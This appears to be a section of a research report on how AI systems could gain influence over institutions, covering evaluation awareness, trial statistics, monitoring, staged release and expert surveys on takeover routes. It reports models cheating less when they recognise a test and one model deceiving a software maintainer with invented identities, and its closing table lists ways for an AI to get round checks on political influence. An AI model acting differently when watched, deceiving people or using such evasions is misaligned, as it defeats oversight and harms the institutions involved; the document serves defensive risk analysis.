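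Recognising a test can also make a model look better behaved. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, then added a line identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while its predecessor's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the result tentative, and it comes from one task and a few days' work.

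In 43 per cent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, an AI judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure was 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct the audit results for the effect.

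A test of institutional influence would be especially easy for an AI to recognise. A convincing fake bank needs a website, a history, staff with plausible careers and customers who mention it elsewhere, and an agent with internet access could look for all of these. An agent without internet access would notice the restriction, which could also suggest a test.

Misconduct in a simulation still matters when the model recognizes that it is in one. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs argues that people can usually tell a game from real life, but that we can't yet assume models can. Mythos 5 repeatedly decided that a real maintainer was simulated, so a model that lies only to people it believes are imaginary may still lie to real ones.

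### How little a few runs can rule out

Suppose an AI has a probability p of gaining some kind of influence in a single trial, and it fails in all of n independent trials. The chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest value of p that the trials leave open, at 95 per cent confidence, is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

| Trials without a success | Success rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
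| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |

Vending-Bench 2 scores are usually based on five runs, which are enough to estimate an average balance but can't rule out something that happens in a third of runs. Longer and more realistic trials would be harder to repeat. Opening thirty shops like Andon Market would take $3 million in starting capital alone, and 300 attempts to influence an American state legislature would mean making six in every state.

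A low success rate may still be dangerous because developers deploy many copies of a model. If an AI had a 1 per cent chance of gaining lasting influence over each company that used it, there would be a 74 per cent chance of seeing no successes in 30 trials. But if 10,000 companies used it, it would gain lasting influence over about 100 of them. This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in the trials as it does afterwards, which is doubtful if it can recognise a test.

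### Whether testing component skills is enough

A common reply is that tests don't need to cover the whole route. If gaining power through a company requires earning money, passing identity checks and keeping a plan going for months, a model that can't do one of these can't complete the route. Developers already use this reasoning. Google sets its thresholds at the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along foreseeable paths. OpenAI says some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them doesn't prove that it has.

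The argument works if the AI needs the skill, the test brings out its full ability, and nobody else can supply what is missing. For example, an AI that forgets its promises after a week could not secretly coordinate a dozen employees for a year. A person could hardly fix this without knowing most of the plan, and would then be running it with the AI.

A sympathetic user can get an AI past an identity check by showing his own passport. Andon Labs offered to restock its agents' vending machines for a fee, and North Korea's remote workers paid Americans to receive their laptops. In each case, a person could supply what was missing in a single transaction, without knowing or caring about the larger purpose.

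A better test would examine an AI working with an ordinary human helper. Researchers could give the agent a budget to hire a person for anything it can't do itself, then count the tasks it still fails. This would remove most failures caused by the lack of a body or a passport. Failures caused by poor judgement about whom to trust might remain, because the agent would first have to choose its helper.

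Passing a test of each component skill is also weak evidence that an AI could carry out a whole takeover. TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* claims that takeovers like the one it describes become possible once AIs have a certain set of dangerous capabilities. But an agent also has to combine its skills without making too many mistakes. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six, including the two that top Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

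An AI's chance of completing a plan depends heavily on whether it can retry failed steps. A better than even chance of at least one success in ten attempts, as in the RepliBench results, requires only about a 7 per cent chance per attempt if the attempts are independent. If a plan has four such steps, an AI that gets one attempt at each has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of completing it, while an AI that gets ten attempts at each has about a 6 per cent chance. Firms that sell companies by email allow many attempts, but a minister who catches an adviser lying may not allow a second. The same component score therefore implies different chances of success in different institutions.

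### Live trials, monitoring and staged access

Some of these problems shrink once real people use the AI. In a supervised live trial, such as Andon Market, everyone who works with the agent can know about it and somebody can intervene. Such trials are good at revealing failures that no one thought to simulate, like a lost staff rota. But because the sponsor signs the contracts and covers the losses, they show little about how an AI would do by itself. There are also too few trials to estimate how often anything happens.

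Monitoring after release covers far more cases, so it could find behaviour too rare to appear in 30 trials. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now monitors its most advanced models in most settings, including all internal uses that involve tools. It adds that monitoring works better when a model's written reasoning reveals its intentions. However, an agent may run on several companies' models, as the matplotlib agent did, and each developer sees only its own model's part of a plan.

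A monitor that checks conversations one at a time would also miss influence that is harmless in any single conversation. Suppose an assistant advises 1,000 officials and always mentions one supplier's strengths before its rivals'. No single answer would be false or even unusual. To detect this, the developer would have to compare many answers, perhaps by asking the same question with the suppliers' names swapped.

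Staged access limits the damage while people learn how a model behaves. OpenAI describes three stages: research in closed environments, use by its own employees, and release to customers. A model needs a safety review between stages, and OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But models are trained without live internet access, which protects the public but also prevents them from dealing with a real bank or official during training. The first institution a model could influence is OpenAI itself, whose employees use it for practical work and help decide whether to release it. Reviewers who didn't use the model would be better placed to decide.

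A slow release could also serve as an experiment. Suppose 100 government offices want an AI assistant to help them choose suppliers. The developer could give it to 50 offices chosen at random, and to the rest a year later. If the first 50 began to favour particular suppliers and the others didn't, the assistant would probably be the cause, even if every conversation had looked innocent. The offices would have agreed to take part. The contracts would be real, so the AI could not treat the situation as a simulation. But the comparison would detect only changes that somebody had thought to measure, and it would miss an AI that behaved well until all 100 offices depended on it.

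## Expert surveys and published lists of routes

Tests can't yet show how well an AI could gain influence over institutions, so anyone deciding which dangers to guard against has to rely partly on specialists' opinions. Some researchers have surveyed them, and others have published lists of ways an AI might take power or cause a catastrophe.

### What safety researchers thought in 2020

For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a questionnaire in August 2020 to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, most of whom worked at leading organisations. Of the 135, 75 (56 per cent) replied.

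The researchers had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then estimate how likely each of five scenarios was. One was the takeover by a single AI in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Two came from Christiano's *What failure looks like*. In one of these, AIs seek influence. In the other, AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, so people permanently lose some of their influence. The last two scenarios were deliberate misuse of AI and a war that AI had made worse. Researchers could also assign probability to "other scenarios".

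The median answer was between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each of the five scenarios, and 20 per cent for the others. The medians could be similar even if each researcher thought one scenario much more likely than the rest. For example, if six people each give 75 per cent to a different option and 5 per cent to each of the remaining five, the median for every option is 5 per cent.

The actual answers also varied a lot. For every scenario, at least one researcher gave 70 per cent or more, while 64 per cent of the researchers gave 10 per cent or less to at least three scenarios. The researchers had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answering at random) to 6 (as certain as about the odds of a fair die).

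Other scenarios received 20 per cent, though most of those that researchers described had no public write-up. About 69 per cent of the researchers had lowered their estimate for the *Superintelligence* scenario since entering the field, perhaps because they had learned of alternatives. Gradual disempowerment became prominent later, and *Why do we need social singularity?* describes it as a new class of scenario. A survey that used the 2020 list today would leave it out, or count part of it under Christiano's story about easily measured goals.

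None of these figures is an estimate for the institutional route, because the scenarios differ mainly in who causes the catastrophe and why, rather than in the means. An AI that bribed its way to control of a government might belong to the *Superintelligence* scenario if it acted alone, or to the influence-seeking one if many AIs were involved. A president who used an obedient AI to do the same would count as misuse. The median researcher gave a total of 50 per cent to the three scenarios in which AIs pursue the wrong goals, but that total includes AIs that use weapons as well as those that use money.

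*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* warns that its scenarios might overlap and describes its results as only "signposts". It also acknowledges that one question combined catastrophes from using AI too much with those from using it too little, and that the instructions should have made this clear.

Survey results also depend on who is asked. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey from 2012 to 2014 in which people in speculative fields, such as the philosophy of AI, put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20 per cent, while ordinary technical researchers put it at around 7 per cent.

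### More recent surveys

Newer surveys that ask which route an AI would take are hard to find. Most ask how likely a catastrophe is or which harms matter most. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) examines disagreement about the overall risk. When asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one expert named the idea that it comes from rogue AI rather than from harms to society that build up slowly. The expert's view is close to the idea of gradual disempowerment, but it is one person's answer.

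The nearest recent equivalent is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw each other's anonymous answers and reasons and could change their own answers. For each of 24 kinds of risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by 2030. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to things like democracy.

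The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for five of the 24 risks.

| Kind of risk | No new precautions | Practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The questionnaire used by Saeri and colleagues also has no separate category for the institutional route. "Dangerous capabilities" includes persuasion and political strategy, but also hacking and weapons development. "Power centralisation" mainly concerns people and organisations that own powerful AI or have access to it. If an AI with its own aims persuaded a ministry to let it choose all the ministry's suppliers, an expert could reasonably put that under dangerous capabilities or misalignment. Saeri and colleagues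 acknowledge that their broad categories may hide important distinctions, but a more detailed list would have made an already long questionnaire too demanding.

These percentages also aren't probabilities of disempowerment, because a market crash that cost $100 billion would count as catastrophic even if every government and court kept working normally.

The experts judged information, finance and national security to be the most vulnerable sectors. For finance, they were thinking largely of fraud, weak security and system failures, not of an honest-looking customer with a hidden purpose. Their judgment is therefore weak evidence about whether banks would open the accounts that an AI's companies would need.

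The experts agreed even less about which risks to worry about most. When each expert chose three of the 24 risks, weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8 per cent, and power centralisation came second, with 23.5 per cent.

The panel was probably more worried than experts in general. People who volunteer for these surveys tend to be concerned already, and the panelists estimated harm only in areas they knew well, which may be the areas that worry them most. Saeri and colleagues also point out that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records.

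Surveys like these are good evidence of what specialists believe and how much they disagree. They are much weaker evidence of what an AI would do, because no AI has ever disempowered humanity and nobody can check which specialists judge such things well. The answers also do not represent 75 or 272 independent opinions, because many people in the field have read the same few essays, and two of the five scenarios in the 2020 questionnaire came from a single blog post. If that post contains a mistake, many respondents may share it. Still, the disagreement gives defenders a reason not to prepare for only one scenario.

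### RAND's three routes to extinction

For the 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND team chose a few methods an AI might use and calculated whether they could kill everyone. The methods were nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, as Michael Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team didn't study whether an AI would try to cause extinction, and it didn't count a global catastrophe or the collapse of society as extinction.

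Physical methods suit this question because they would have to reach everyone to cause extinction, and researchers can estimate how many people would survive. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Launching all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors too. The team could not rule out extinction from a combination of pathogens, or from the secret production of a few hundred megatons of extremely powerful greenhouse gases. Based on these results, Vermeer recommends specific precautions: restricting such gases, watching for pandemics and reducing nuclear arsenals.

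Disempowerment doesn't require reaching everyone. An AI might need only the cooperation of a few hundred officials and the indifference of everyone else. There is no calculation like the one for warheads to show how many officials would be enough.

Existential Risk Observatory uses the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 to show that conquest can take far fewer deaths than extinction. The bombing killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 per cent of the Netherlands' population of nine million, and the country then surrendered. The example is much less relevant to an AI that relies on money and persuasion, because the Germans had an invading army. They also lost control of the country five years later.

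RAND's report considers persuasion only as a step towards a physical attack. As Existential Risk Observatory notes, the report treats deceiving people who can order a nuclear strike as a serious risk. It then sets this risk aside because a single nuclear winter would probably not kill everyone. An AI that could control such officials would still matter to someone studying disempowerment, even if they never launched a strike. Existential Risk Observatory also criticises the assumption that an AI would need widespread, capable robots to spread a pathogen, since it might hire people instead.

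RAND has done some work on disempowerment. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) deals with how governments and developers should prepare for an AI that people can't control. The extinction study leaves the subject out because its question was narrower.

### Abilities and kinds of power

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats loss of control mainly as a matter of what AI systems can do. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the report concludes that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. Axios adds that to do so, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

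The list helps a developer decide what to test, but it is less useful to a bank or a ministry, because the same abilities could serve an AI that hacks power stations or one that runs a lobbying firm. It may also include abilities that the institutional route doesn't require, because an AI whose owner values it may never have to resist shutdown. The conclusion about today's systems predates the incident in which Mythos 5 invented identities to deceive a software maintainer. That incident falls far short of loss of control, but it involved two of the listed abilities, hiding actions and using real-world systems.

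In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) start from power instead of ability. They argue that laws treat AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure, and so don't account for some systems now making decisions that institutions used to make, such as who gets a loan or a job interview. They propose treating these systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They base this on what the systems do, and stress that it doesn't make AI a person.

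They sort power into five kinds: economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical. In the ordinary sense of these words, an AI has economic power if it controls money or jobs, epistemic power if people depend on it for knowledge, and narrative power if it shapes the stories they tell about events. It has authoritative power if its decisions bind people, and physical power if it controls machines or weapons.

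Four of these five kinds of power include something an AI could gain through institutions, while RAND's three routes all end in the use of physical power. The five kinds are therefore a much better starting point for thinking about disempowerment. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want to use them to see where AI upsets the balance between the four actors and design checks between them. But an official who learns that an AI might gain authoritative power still doesn't know which form to read more carefully or which meeting to attend.

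### Complete lists and usable lists

It is easy to make a list of routes to power complete if its headings are broad enough. Every route either uses physical force or doesn't, so a list with just those two headings is complete but useless. A list is useful to defenders when each heading corresponds to something they can check, but headings that narrow always leave some plans out.

*Threat Model Literature Review*, a forum post that assesses several accounts of AI catastrophe, describes both sides of the trade-off between breadth and specificity. It lists the breadth of Carlsmith's 2021 argument, which covers many other accounts, as a strength, but adds that this may also be a weakness because being specific matters. It criticizes Christiano's influence-seeking scenario as hard to judge because it doesn't specify which systems people have automated. It also asks why people wouldn't pass a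 law to keep military decisions in human hands, the kind of safeguard one can propose only after naming a particular system. However, the post warns that a detailed account of how developers train an AI may become outdated if they change their methods.

Plans that combine several methods are hard to classify, even in a long list of risks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that many of more than 1,600 documented risks don't fit neatly into one category. The 24 categories that Saeri and colleagues used come from the same collection, whose compilers put each risk in the category that fitted best. That works for counting risks, but a plan that uses a company to pay for propaganda then appears under only one heading, so people responsible for the other heading may never see it.

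Political influence, for example, is a single route in most broad lists, but one account that *Threat Model Literature Review* summarises divides it into spreading disinformation and lobbying politicians. The table below divides it further, into forms that people have used or that AI systems could use now. The checks it lists, and the ways around them, are illustrative.

| Form of political influence | A possible check | A way around the check |
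|---|---|---|
| The AI's company gives money to candidates | Limits on donations and a public record of donors | Give through individuals who share its aims |
| The company hires lobbyists | A register of who pays each lobbyist | Fund a research institute that makes the same case |
| The AI bribes officials | Audits of officials' wealth | Promise them a job after they leave office |
| It gets an ally appointed to run an agency | An independent appointments panel | Win over somebody who already works there |
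| It advises officials who use it at work | A colleague who compares the options without AI | Influence small decisions that nobody reviews |
| It builds a movement among its users | A developer who compares what it tells different users | Leave its human followers to spread the message |

Each row identifies a measure that someone could carry out. For example, a legislature could create the register of lobbyists, and a ministry could decide which purchases need a second opinion. The term "authoritative power" covers all six rows but doesn't identify any of these measures.

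The table is also incomplete. An AI's company could pay for a lawsuit to overturn a rule, or the AI could send a regulator thousands of comments under different names. It might also think of something no person has tried. A seventh row for "any other political influence" would make the table complete, but nobody could fill in its second column. The "other scenarios" option in the 2020 survey had the same problem, so it was the least useful to defenders even though it got the highest median probability.

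Broad lists are still useful for finding what a detailed list has missed. Comparing RAND's three routes with the five kinds of power shows that RAND's list leaves out money and public opinion as sources of power in their own right. A detailed list is useful for checking which methods a particular measure would help against. For example, tracing payments to the person or system behind them would help against donations, lobbying and bribes, but not against free advice or unpaid campaigning.
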